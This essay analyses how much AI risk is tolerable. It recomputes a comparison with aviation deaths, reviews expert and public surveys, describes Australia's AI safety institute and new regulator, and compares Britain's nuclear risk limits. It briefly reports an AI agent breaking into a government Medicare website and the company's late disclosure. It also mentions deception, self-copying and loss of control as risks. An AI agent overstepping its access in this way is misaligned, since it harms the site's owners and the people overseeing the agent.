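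The article compares AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day, or 1,825 a year. With about 330 people on each, roughly 600,000 people would die a year, which is 4,000 times 150.

The article doesn't show how a forecast becomes 600,000 deaths a year, but its range of 2% to 12% for a catastrophe by 2100 matches the results of a forecasting tournament held between June and October 2022. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament included both specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Participants gave a separate, lower probability for human extinction.

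The forecasts for AI reproduce the published figures closely if we assume a world population of 8 billion, count 800 million deaths for a catastrophe short of extinction and spread the total over 75 years:

| Step | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Part of that chance that is extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected deaths from extinction | 30.4 million | 240 million |
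| Expected deaths from smaller catastrophes | 14 million | 72 million |
| Total per year, over 75 years | 592,000 | 4.16 million |
| Divided by 150 aviation deaths | about 3,950 | about 27,700 |

Noetel gives 4,000 for the lower estimate and 30,000 for "AI experts", so the researchers probably did something very similar. If so, about two-thirds of the 4,000 comes from a forecast of a less than 0.5% chance that everyone dies.

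The result is proportional to the forecast. If both of the superforecasters' probabilities were ten times lower or higher, the comparison would change like this:

| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Expected deaths per year | Multiple of aviation deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.213% | 59,200 | about 400 |
| 2.13% | 592,000 | about 4,000 |
| 21.3% | 5.92 million | about 40,000 |

For AI to be as safe as aviation on this measure, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 would have to be about one in 185,000. Noetel argues that even the lowest expert estimate far exceeds what the public will tolerate. The arithmetic supports him only in that the estimate is far above the aviation level. Even if the superforecasters exaggerated the danger a hundredfold, AI would still be more dangerous than flying. But the figure of 4,000 itself deserves little weight.

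### How good the forecasts are

Noetel describes the people behind the 2% to 12% range as having proven records in prediction tournaments. That is true of the superforecasters, who gave the 2%, but the 12% came from AI specialists chosen for their knowledge of the subject. The superforecasters also earned their records on short-term questions, and nobody has a record of predicting catastrophes eight decades ahead.

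The tournament's organisers had hoped the two groups would persuade each other, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that they failed to converge, despite prizes for accuracy. It's hard to treat either figure as a measurement when well-informed people argue for months and still differ almost sixfold.

The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament ended. A forecaster who had seen the AI models of 2026 might give a much higher figure, or a lower one if the world had handled those models better than expected.

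The period also makes a large difference. The university's article presents the 4,000 figure as the risk of "current AI development", but it is an average over the rest of the century, and most of the danger comes from systems that did not exist when the forecasters made their predictions. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01%. If a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, that is 10,000 expected deaths a year over the eight years from 2022, or about 67 times the aviation figure. With the same death toll, their forecast for 2100 gives about 1,500 times the aviation figure.

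A newer survey by some of the same researchers produced much higher probabilities. In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds. They thought 18 of the 24 have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce the risks. They put that number at five if practical precautions are taken.

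But these experts defined catastrophe much more broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The financial threshold is low, at about a fifth of Anterola and colleagues' estimate of yearly cybercrime losses. Even if every such catastrophe killed a million people, a 10% chance over five years would mean 20,000 expected deaths a year, or 133 times the aviation figure. This multiple is far below 4,000, despite the far higher probability, because the assumed death toll is so much smaller. The 4,000 figure therefore depends as much on the assumed death toll as on the probability.

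Neil Thompson of MIT, who worked on the newer survey, said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks of this size as intolerable. He is surely right, but those industries can estimate their risks from operating experience and engineering data, while the AI figures come from expert judgement.

### Whether flying is a fair comparison

Passengers choose to fly and benefit from the trip, whereas an AI catastrophe would also kill people who had never used AI. On the superforecasters' figures, each person's yearly risk of dying in an AI catastrophe is about one in 13,500. Someone who takes four flights a year has a yearly risk of about one in 7.5 million of dying from flying. For that person, AI is about 550 times riskier than flying. Comparing total deaths gives a ratio of 4,000 because it spreads the risk of flying over everyone, including the many people who never fly.

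The same difference is also a reason to hold AI to a stricter standard than aviation, because people generally accept more danger from things they choose, such as skiing, than from things others impose on them. Another reason is that aviation deaths come in many separate accidents, while most of the expected deaths from AI come from a single event that nobody could recover from. Anyone who gives large disasters extra weight, as the Dutch nuclear rule does, would want AI to be much safer than planes, even if the expected number of deaths were the same.

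Aviation also became safe partly by learning from crashes. Investigators recovered the wreckage, worked out what had failed and changed the rules. AI developers can learn from small incidents in the same way, but a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese compared AI's effect on society to that of commercial air travel a century ago, according to The New Daily's *PM outlines standards for AI, data centres in major speech* (2026). Flying was far more dangerous in the 1920s than it is now, which makes the comparison less comforting.

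The comparison's most serious gap is that it counts only the deaths AI might cause. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI prevented one death in a hundred, it would save roughly as many people as the superforecasters' figures suggest it would kill. An airline's safety record doesn't need this adjustment because flying saves relatively few lives. The lives AI saved would not simply cancel the danger, however, because extinction would also prevent every future generation, which a count of deaths leaves out, and a slower approach might secure most of the medical benefits at lower risk.

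### A limit or a wish

Almost nobody would say that AI should be less safe than a plane. The article doesn't report that respondents were told of any downsides to the aviation standard, such as higher prices or a later cure for a disease, so they may have seen no reason to disagree with it. Many respondents probably meant that AI companies should take as much care as airlines do, which is different from setting a maximum probability of disaster.

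The survey's results suggest people were not setting a numerical limit. Half refused a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The other half accepted the trade or at least did not reject it, although a 1% risk is, by the calculation above, nearly 2,000 times what the aviation standard would allow. If both questions went to the whole sample, at least 44% of respondents wanted aviation-grade safety but did not refuse the trade. Their answers could be consistent, because they may have wanted AI to be very safe in general but been willing to take a risk for an enormous reward.

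The question about delay is better evidence of what people value, because it asks them to weigh a benefit against a drawback. Waiting ten years would reduce the risk by 4.5 percentage points, which is worthwhile only for someone who thinks a catastrophe is more than about 22 times as bad as the delay (1/0.045 = 22). So 80% of respondents in effect put this ratio above about 22, and an adviser needs such a ratio to say when to hold back a model. Noetel reports majority support even for delays of 50 years, which is longer than many of the respondents can expect to live.

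Even so, the delay question is easier to answer than a real decision would be to make. Its premise is that waiting would work, but a delay in Australia alone, like one in Britain alone, would achieve little. It also expresses the sacrifice in years rather than in particular things people would have to do without. And people who don't want advanced AI anyway would give up little by delaying it. In the 2024 round, four in ten Australians supported developing AI and three in ten opposed it.

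After that earlier round, one of the researchers said they did not know whether making the trade-offs more prominent would have changed the answers, and asked for suggestions. The questions about delay and the 1% risk partly address this. The survey could be improved further by asking about the trade-offs of the aviation standard itself, for example whether people would still want it if it kept a useful medical model off the market for five years.

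Noetel doubts that safety and adoption conflict as much as this implies. The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, had argued that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort" because badly designed rules could slow innovation. Noetel replies that distrust holds people back. 57% of respondents named privacy as a barrier to using AI, and 32% said they didn't trust the companies that make it. According to Information Age's *Aussies more scared than excited about AI*, the campaign group Australians for AI Safety had made a similar case before the 2025 election, arguing that strong safety rules had helped aviation flourish.

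The government has adopted much of this argument. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said that the benefits and safety of AI "are not a trade-off". That is often true of a bank's chatbot, which customers will avoid if it leaks their data. It is less plausible for a frontier model that could both speed up drug research and help someone make a weapon. Holding back such a model would have a real downside, and the 80% who would accept a ten-year delay were told that waiting had a downside.

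### What Australia's institute is for

The Australian government announced an AI safety institute on 25 November 2025. Ayres (2025), the industry minister, said the institute would strengthen public confidence in AI and in the institutions that govern it. Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute* reported that the institute would also ensure that AI companies complied with Australian law.

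By February 2026 the institute's role was narrower. In a briefing for ministers, released in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), officials wrote that it "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and has no statutory powers. It is a branch of the department, with four teams and A$29.8 million over four years. One team looks for new risks, another tests advanced models, a third advises other agencies, and the fourth tracks whether regulators act on the risks the institute finds.

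Australia's AI Safety Institute works with the national signals-intelligence agency and the national science agency, CSIRO. It has agreements with frontier AI companies and takes part in joint tests with other countries' institutes, including tests of whether AI agents leak data or help with fraud. It has also begun its own safety testing of frontier systems, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

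Neither the institute's description of its work nor the released text of the briefings says how much risk is acceptable. The February briefing speaks of reducing "avoidable harm" and enabling "better deployment decisions", but applying either phrase requires a value judgement. Almost any harm from a model could be avoided by not releasing it. *Keep Australians safe*, the government's safety policy from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says that building expertise in advanced AI will inform "when and how to respond", which leaves the decision for later.

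People who follow the subject disagree about which harms the institute should cover. In a survey reported by Cyber Daily, 58% of respondents wanted it to cover both catastrophic risks and broader problems such as privacy and bias, 31% wanted it to focus on catastrophic risks, and 11% wanted it to focus on the broader problems. Only 9% of Australians had heard of the institute or the national AI plan, according to Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026).

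### A regulator after the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 10 November Albanese announced a separate AI safety regulator, which will be able to impose heavy penalties. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six standards that the government plans to put into law. Companies will have to keep models secure during development and use, identify and reduce major risks, report cybersecurity incidents, allow independent assessment, publish their safety frameworks and adapt as the rules change.

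The standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026). The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that companies will have to accept independent checks of their models. These requirements cover much of what Noetel asked for in January, though the six standards do not include protection for whistleblowers.

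Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards but told the Australian Financial Review that the regulator would be effective only if Australia became part of the frontier AI supply chain, for instance by attracting companies to train models there. She has a point about influence, since a company that trains its models elsewhere has less to lose by leaving the Australian market. But a regulator that depends on attracting those companies may hesitate to impose strict limits on them.

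As reported, the six standards set no threshold for what counts as a "major" risk and no limit on how much of it may remain after a company has reduced it. Parliament could not sensibly fill this gap with aviation's figure of one in 30 million, because no test could show whether a model met it. Aviation's reporting rules would be much easier to copy. OpenAI told the Australian government about the June breach only in September, in an email to a general public inbox.

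## How experts and the public weigh AI's risks and benefits

The Australian survey recorded what the public wants, but nobody put the same questions to the people who advise the Australian government, so it can't show whether advisers and the public differ. In a German study, AI researchers and ordinary people did rate the same imagined futures, but the researchers were academics rather than safety institute staff.

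### Seventy-one imagined futures

For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from improving our health to destroying humanity. Each participant rated 15 of them, drawn at random, on how likely they were, how risky they would be for the participant personally, how useful they would be, and whether they would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the six-point scales to run from −100 to +100, so one step is worth 40 points.

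A panel company recruited 1,354 members of the public, chosen to resemble the German population. After the researchers removed incomplete and careless responses, 1,100 people remained, though the study's summary gives the figure as 1,110. The 119 experts came from the researchers' own contacts and from lists of recent authors in the field, and most lived in Germany. The study uses the word "expert" somewhat loosely, because 62 of them described themselves only as well informed or as having basic knowledge.

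The final version appeared in the journal AI & Society in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*, but the detailed ratings here come from the 2025 preprint. Participants answered in early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, so both groups may think differently now, according to Petrova's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (2026).

| Average rating | Experts | Public |
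|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | +25.2 | +12.7 |
| Personal risk | +19.3 | +34.7 |
| Benefit | +15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts saw less risk and more benefit, but the gaps were modest. The 15-point difference in risk ratings is less than half a step on the original scale. The two groups ranked the scenarios in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.86 between their ratings of overall value. Both strongly disliked the idea of criminals misusing AI and liked the idea of AI making medical diagnoses. They disagreed more about giving AI authority. The public rated AI judges at −43, while the experts rated them at −12.

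### What it means to give risk half the weight

Brauner and colleagues then examined how people's views of risk and benefit related to their overall verdict on AI. They averaged each person's ratings and used linear regression, a method that finds the weights that best reproduce the verdicts. On the scale from −100 to +100, the results were:

Experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

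Public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

Risk has about a third of the weight of benefit in the experts' formula (0.195/0.623 = 0.31) and about half in the public's (0.361/0.703 = 0.51).

If two members of the public see equal benefit in AI but one rates its risk 10 points higher, the formula predicts that this person's verdict will be 3.6 points lower. About 5 extra points of benefit would offset that. Among experts, the same difference in risk lowers the predicted verdict by only 2 points, and 3 extra points of benefit would offset it.

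One of the scenarios was that AI "decides on medical treatments". The experts gave it 12.8 for risk and 55.1 for benefit, while the public gave it 45.9 and 5.8. Putting each group's ratings into its own formula gives

Experts: −10.1 − 0.195 × 12.8 + 0.623 × 55.1 = +21.7

Public: −3.6 − 0.361 × 45.9 + 0.703 × 5.8 = −16.1.

The public's actual verdict was −15.1, very close to the prediction, while the experts' was +38.5, well above it. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so their average could easily be off by 20 points. The formulas also describe differences between people across many scenarios, not any one scenario.

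We can also swap the formulas to see whether the weights explain the disagreement:

| | Experts' formula | Public's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings | +21.7 | +30.5 |
| Public's ratings | −15.4 | −16.1 |

The groups would disagree about AI doctors even if they weighed risk and benefit identically, because changing the formula moves the verdict by at most 9 points, while changing the ratings moves it by at least 37. The same is true of the averages over all the scenarios. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' formula gives −20.1, almost the same as the public's own verdict of −19.7. The experts give risk less weight, but their formula also starts from a lower baseline, and the two differences nearly cancel out.

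Brauner and colleagues also compared scenarios instead of people, and the results support this reading. The weight on risk was almost the same for both groups, at 0.48 for experts and 0.50 for the public. So the headline difference between a third and a half is real but easy to overstate. The experts and the public disagree mainly about how risky and how useful AI will be.

Better information would not necessarily bring the public's views in line with those of experts. Brauner and colleagues suggest that limited knowledge and negative portrayals of AI may make people focus on its downsides, but they also cite research in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. Participants also rated the risk to themselves, so different answers can both be correct. For the scenario in which AI threatens "my professional future", the public rated the risk at +15 and the experts rated it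 at −13. An AI researcher in their thirties may well have less to fear from AI than a 51-year-old office worker.

A government also can't use these weights to decide how much risk is acceptable. Under the simple rule for holding back a model, an adviser compares how bad a harmful release would be with how bad a needless delay would be. If we used the public's weights for that comparison, harm would count about half as much as lost benefit, and the public would want a release unless harm was at least 66% likely. That threshold is absurd, and the Australians who refused a 1% risk of catastrophe plainly did not apply it.

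The calculation fails because the risk scale stops at 100, so a lost job and the end of humanity can both get the top score even though one is vastly worse. The public rated the personal risk from AI destroying humanity at 42, below the 58 they gave to AI deciding on hiring and firing. They probably rated extinction lower because they thought it was unlikely, although a separate question already covered likelihood.

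### Optimism and shared worries

A larger survey found a similar gap in optimism. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers collected from 4,260 AI researchers worldwide in June and July 2024. Of these, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey a year earlier. Over a third of the public, but fewer than 1% of the researchers, did not think AI could have any positive effect on people's lives.

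American surveys from 2024 had similar results. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues reported for the Pew Research Center that 76% of AI experts expected to benefit from AI personally, compared with 24% of American adults. But O'Donovan and colleagues note that both groups in the Pew survey wanted more regulation. An adviser who expects great things from AI can still want strict rules for it, as most people do with medicines.

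The researchers and the British public also largely agreed about harms. Both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime in their top three. They differed only on the fourth, where the public chose worse customer service and the researchers chose less contact between people.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked the researchers to name their single biggest worry. Only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence, while 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Another 4% named the problem of keeping AI aligned with human values and under human control. O'Donovan and colleagues see these results as a corrective to the attention given to long-term, speculative risks in AI safety research.

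The 3% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each researcher named only their top worry, so the 3% excludes anyone who greatly feared extinction but feared misinformation slightly more. Fewer than one in ten of the invited researchers took part, and they answered two years before AI agents began breaking into other organisations.

### What would make people act

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of the 1,063 respondents answered 15 questions. In each question, they picked the most and least compelling of four messages, so they saw each of the 18 messages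 about three times.

Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also scored consistently high. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups of respondents, though adults aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The method forces people to choose, which prevents them from rating everything as very important. But it only ranks the themes against each other, so one would have come last even if every message had persuaded half the respondents to sign a petition, or none of them. Nobody in the experiment signed anything. Each theme had three messages, so the wording also matters a good deal. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental-health theme's score, which would otherwise have been about average.

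Trippenbach and his colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they were looking for effective campaign themes. They hope that concern about jobs and children will build political demand for measures that also reduce catastrophic risks. That may work, but a minister should be careful about interpreting the result, because a petition about jobs is weak evidence of whether its signatories would support delaying a useful model that might help someone make a virus.

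### How experts rank the dangers

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give the full results of the survey of 272 experts that the University of Queensland publicised. Besides estimating the chance that each of the 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, the experts rated its severity on a scale from 1 to 5. These five had the highest average severity if organisations and governments take no additional precautions:

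| Risk | Severity | Chance of catastrophe | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" is a broad category that includes deception, weapons design and an AI's ability to copy itself, whether people misuse these abilities or the AI acts alone. It overlaps with the weapons category. The severity scores are nearly tied and their ranges overlap, so their order in the table means very little.

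The experts expected practical, cost-effective precautions to help with some risks more than others. When they assumed such precautions, their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from competition fell by about ten percentage points, to 7%. The five risks that stayed above 10% were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, unemployment with inequality, and concentration of power. The survey described the precautions only in general terms, so each expert had to imagine what they would be.

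The experts rated severity only for risks they knew well, but Saeri and colleagues asked all of them to choose their three biggest concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, though only 27% of the experts chose them. Experts' concerns, too, can differ from their severity ratings. Relying too heavily on AI, or using it unsafely, ranked eighth among their concerns but only 20th by severity.

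### Which of these harms the institutes test for

| Harm | American message test | Expert ranking | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Most persuasive theme | Above 10% chance of catastrophe even with precautions | Very little |
| Children and relationships | Highly persuasive | No exact equivalent | Some AISI research on emotional reliance |
| Weapons and hacking | Modest for weapons; hacking not included | Among the most severe, and the most common concern | The main subject in Britain and the United States |
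| Loss of control or extinction | Least persuasive | High, as part of dangerous capabilities | AISI tests autonomy and safeguards |
| Concentration of power | Inequality, a related theme, scored low | Among the most severe | None |

The institutes' focus on hacking and weapons fits the expert ranking well. It also has some public support, since cybercrime was among the British public's top three harms. The institutes' priorities differ most from the public's on jobs, where many experts agree with the public.

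The institutes have a partial defence. A tester can find out in a few weeks whether a model can break into a network, but cannot tell from examining a single model how many accountants it will put out of work or how much power its maker will gain. Those outcomes depend on what competitors, employers and governments do, so finance ministries and competition authorities are better placed to deal with them.

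The defence works only if those other bodies do the job and ministers remember what the tests leave out. Tests for hacking and biology cover the harms that are easiest to measure. If ministers treat passing them as proof that a model is safe, the choice of tests will determine which harms can delay a release, even though nobody has argued that unemployment matters less than hacking.

### Why widespread fear leads to little action

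General polls show much more alarm than the message test might suggest. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% said AI was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

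These polls came a year after the message test, and the events of 2026 may have changed some minds, but the results would be compatible even if opinions had stayed the same. Quinnipiac's figure includes people who are only somewhat concerned, and telling a pollster so takes little effort. The message test compared extinction with concerns about jobs and children. If 73 of 100 people feared extinction, 70 of those 73 could still fear something else more.

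In June 2025 Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In various polls, however, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Each has research behind it, but the message test recorded only which messages people chose, so it can't show which explanation is right.

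Nuclear weapons do not fit easily with the first of these. Nuclear war could kill almost everyone, yet the 1983 film *The Day After*, which depicts one, mobilised the public. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many could remember the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that is correct, the obstacle is mainly a lack of experience, and a serious AI accident could change public behaviour quickly. Internet search data give this some support. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction and rose only in August 2025, after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots.

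A simpler explanation for the lack of protest is that people may think preventing extinction is the authorities' job. Almost everyone wants aircraft to be safe, but hardly anyone writes to a politician about engine inspections. Someone who expects AI to be as safe as flying, as most of the Australians did, could reasonably leave the details to inspectors. Ministers would therefore be wrong to treat a lack of protest as permission to accept more risk.

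In Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, which covered 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Most of the evidence in this section comes from Europe and North America. An international standard based on it could be stricter than people in Indonesia or Brazil want, though people who are excited about AI would not necessarily accept a greater chance of disaster.

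### Nobody has surveyed the advisers

No one seems to have published a survey of how much risk from AI the staff of AI safety institutes, or the people who advise ministers, would accept. Schuett and colleagues surveyed government employees, among others, about what kind of thresholds to set, but did not ask how high the thresholds should be.

Saeri and colleagues' panel may come closest to including the right people. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës, who lead the EU's scientific panel, are among the study's many co-authors, a large number of whom also took part as experts. The experts estimated how likely and how severe the harms were, but the researchers called risks of this size intolerable by the usual standards. The experts might well agree with that judgment, but the researchers did not ask them about it.

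Any claim about a gap between advisers and the public therefore relies on official documents and on surveys of other experts, and both can mislead. Documents contain only what an institution was willing to publish, often after ministers had narrowed its remit, and its staff may privately want stricter or looser limits. The academics surveyed may not share the views of people who chose careers testing AI for dangers.

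Academics' views on loss of control seem to be a very poor substitute for those of AISI's directors. In Brauner and colleagues' study, the academics thought it unlikely that humans would lose control of AI within ten years (−24), while the public leaned towards thinking it likely (+18). AISI's directors warned the Prime Minister in November 2026 that AI could outgrow people's ability to control it. Their warning puts them closer to the German public of 2023 than to the German academics, although AI progressed for nearly four years between the study and the warning, and many of those academics may have changed their minds.

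AISI could easily compare expert and public views directly by putting the Australian survey's question about a ten-year delay to its own staff, anonymously, and to a random sample of the British public.

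## Whose view of acceptable risk should the advice follow?

If AISI's staff and the British public answered the question about a ten-year delay differently, ministers would have to decide which answer should guide the advice. Governments faced this problem with chemicals and nuclear power long before AI, and scholars have defended four main ways of dealing with it.

### Leaving the values to politicians

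The traditional view is that advisers should report facts and elected politicians should supply the values. The best argument for it is that voters can remove a minister who accepts too much risk, but not a virologist at an institute. Years of studying viruses also don't make anyone better at deciding how many deaths a new technology is worth.

But the facts that reach the minister already contain value judgements. Before testers report that a model "did not cross the threshold", somebody has decided where the threshold lies and how much evidence is enough, which is a value judgement because of inductive risk. Koessler and colleagues add that even the type of rule can reflect an ethical view, which people rarely state. A limit on expected deaths puts general welfare first, while a rule requiring the consent of the people affected puts their individual rights first. A model that slightly endangered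 everyone and greatly helped a few thousand patients might satisfy the first rule but would almost certainly break the second.

Politicians also have to set a limit on risk. Until they do, companies decide how much risk society bears each time they release a model.

### Offering options

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described a role for advisers who want to be useful without choosing for the politician. An issue advocate argues for one course of action. An honest broker sets out several and explains what follows from each, so that politicians can choose according to their own values. (Burnham used the phrase differently, for a country that mediates between others.)

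Suppose a new model is unusually good at virology. An institute acting as an honest broker might give a minister these options:

| Option | What the minister would have to believe |
|---|---|
| Release the model now | The chance of an attack is low, or rivals will soon offer the same help anyway |
| Give it only to vetted laboratories for three months | Vetting will stop most attackers, and other users can wait |
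| Hold it back until its safeguards improve | Delay will remove much of the danger, and an attack would be far worse than the lost benefits |

This is better than a test result alone, because a minister who rejects the advice can say which assumption was wrong. But the adviser still chooses the options. The table doesn't include halting work on the company's next model, and a minister who never sees that option is unlikely to choose it. An adviser can also make a preferred option look moderate by placing it between two extremes. Pielke thought a group with varied views could do this job better than a single expert, which is a reason to include some people who distrust AI companies and some who distrust regulators.

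### Correcting misplaced fear

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more worried about the public's mistakes. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) and earlier work, he argued that people judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example, and that when an outcome frightens them they pay too little attention to its probability. In one of his experiments, students asked to put a price on removing a small risk of cancer offered far less than ten times as much when the risk was ten times as large. Sunstein therefore wants experts and cost-benefit analysis to act as a check on public fear.

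The case for this is that misplaced fear can kill people. If £10 million would prevent either one death from a notorious chemical or ten deaths on the roads, a government that spends it on the chemical prevents nine fewer deaths.

But experts can correct a mistake only if they know the right answer. Road-safety experts have millions of accidents to learn from, whereas the superforecasters and AI specialists in the 2022 tournament differed almost sixfold on the chance of an AI catastrophe. The same psychology can also make people too relaxed about AI, because nobody can remember an AI catastrophe. Sunstein recognised that people neglect dangers they can't easily picture, and he supported special precautions against catastrophes whose probability is unknown, so his view doesn't imply that governments should worry less about AI than the public does.

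### Counting more than deaths

The psychologist Paul Slovic thought that people who seem to misjudge risk often just define it differently from experts. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he described a study in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, both put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. The experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths. Other people also cared about whether those exposed had any choice or control, whether the danger could kill many people at once, and whether the people who bore the risks also got the benefits.

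These are legitimate concerns, and they apply strongly to AI. Someone who has never used a chatbot could still die in an epidemic that a chatbot helped to start. Regulators can write these concerns into their limits. Koessler and colleagues point out that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are especially vulnerable.

But dread can also come from ignorance or prejudice, and a government that spends more on preventing dreaded deaths has less money to prevent ordinary ones. A minister can't learn from Slovic's findings which fears deserve the extra money.

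Sunstein and Slovic are partly answering different questions. If people think an attack is likely next year and good evidence shows that it isn't, experts should correct them. If people know the probability and still object more to a risk that others impose on them than to one they choose, they have made no factual mistake. To tell these cases apart, someone has to give people the facts and ask whether they still object.

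### How Britain published a tolerable risk

British regulators tried something like this for nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield led the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a power station planned in Suffolk. In 1986 he concluded that public opinion should "underlie the evaluation of risk", but that people had too little information to understand how the state regulated nuclear safety. He asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which licensed nuclear sites, to publish the levels of risk it thought tolerable so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond.

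The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) even though many experts disliked the idea. Some believed that the figures were too uncertain and too difficult for most people to grasp, and others that public discussion would only provoke needless objections. HSE wrote that whether a risk is tolerable is not a matter "for experts alone, but for the people who have to bear the risks".

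HSE distinguished a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk if they are willing to live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and still want it reduced where possible. They accept a risk if they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. The 1992 edition gave three main figures:

| Yearly risk of death | What it means | How HSE justified it |
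|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that a large group of workers should bear | About the most that any such group ordinarily accepted; only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from one large industrial plant | A tenth of the workers' limit, and about the average risk of dying in traffic |
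| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | About the risk of electrocution at home, which doesn't make people change their behaviour |

Where the public's risk fell between the second and third figures, operators had to keep reducing it until further reduction would cost far more than it was worth.

The workers' limit is less strict than it may look, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 every year for 40 years adds up to about a 4% chance of death. HSE's comparison shows that many people lived with such a risk, but it doesn't show that they were content to, since a miner may have had few other ways to earn a living. The traffic comparison also has a weakness, since people choose to drive.

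HSE gave little reason for making the public's limit ten times stricter than the workers', writing only that "it seems clear" that the gap should be at least that large. But the gap puts a number on one of Slovic's concerns. Workers are paid for the risk and can in principle leave, while a plant's neighbours may face the danger without benefiting from the plant. Accident statistics could not have shown that ten was the right number, but people could argue about it because HSE had published it.

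### How people could challenge the figures

HSE's parent body, the Health and Safety Commission, invited comments. The deadline was 6 May 1988, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament. The commission published all the comments that November. Another public inquiry, led by the barrister Michael Barnes, then examined the figures more closely as it considered a proposed nuclear power station at Hinkley Point in Somerset.

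Barnes thought the limit for members of the public should be 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large industrial plants in general, but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations, partly because new stations could broadly achieve it. Barnes also suggested that the average risk to workers at a plant should not exceed 1 in 5,000. HSE declined to make this a limit because an operator could lower the average without making anyone safer, for example by including office staff.

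HSE also abandoned its 1988 suggestion that one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable for a whole programme of modern reactors. By 1992 it thought it difficult or impossible to say from risk alone how many reactors society should tolerate, partly because companies would propose them one at a time. It applied a limit to each plant instead. AI companies also release models one at a time, so a government that only limited the risk from each model would miss how small risks add up across many models.

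People outside HSE therefore influenced the outcome, and for new power stations they got a figure ten times stricter. But HSE still decided which objections to accept. It left Parliament and the public to decide the larger question of whether nuclear power's benefits were worth its risks.

### Why the figures would not work for AI

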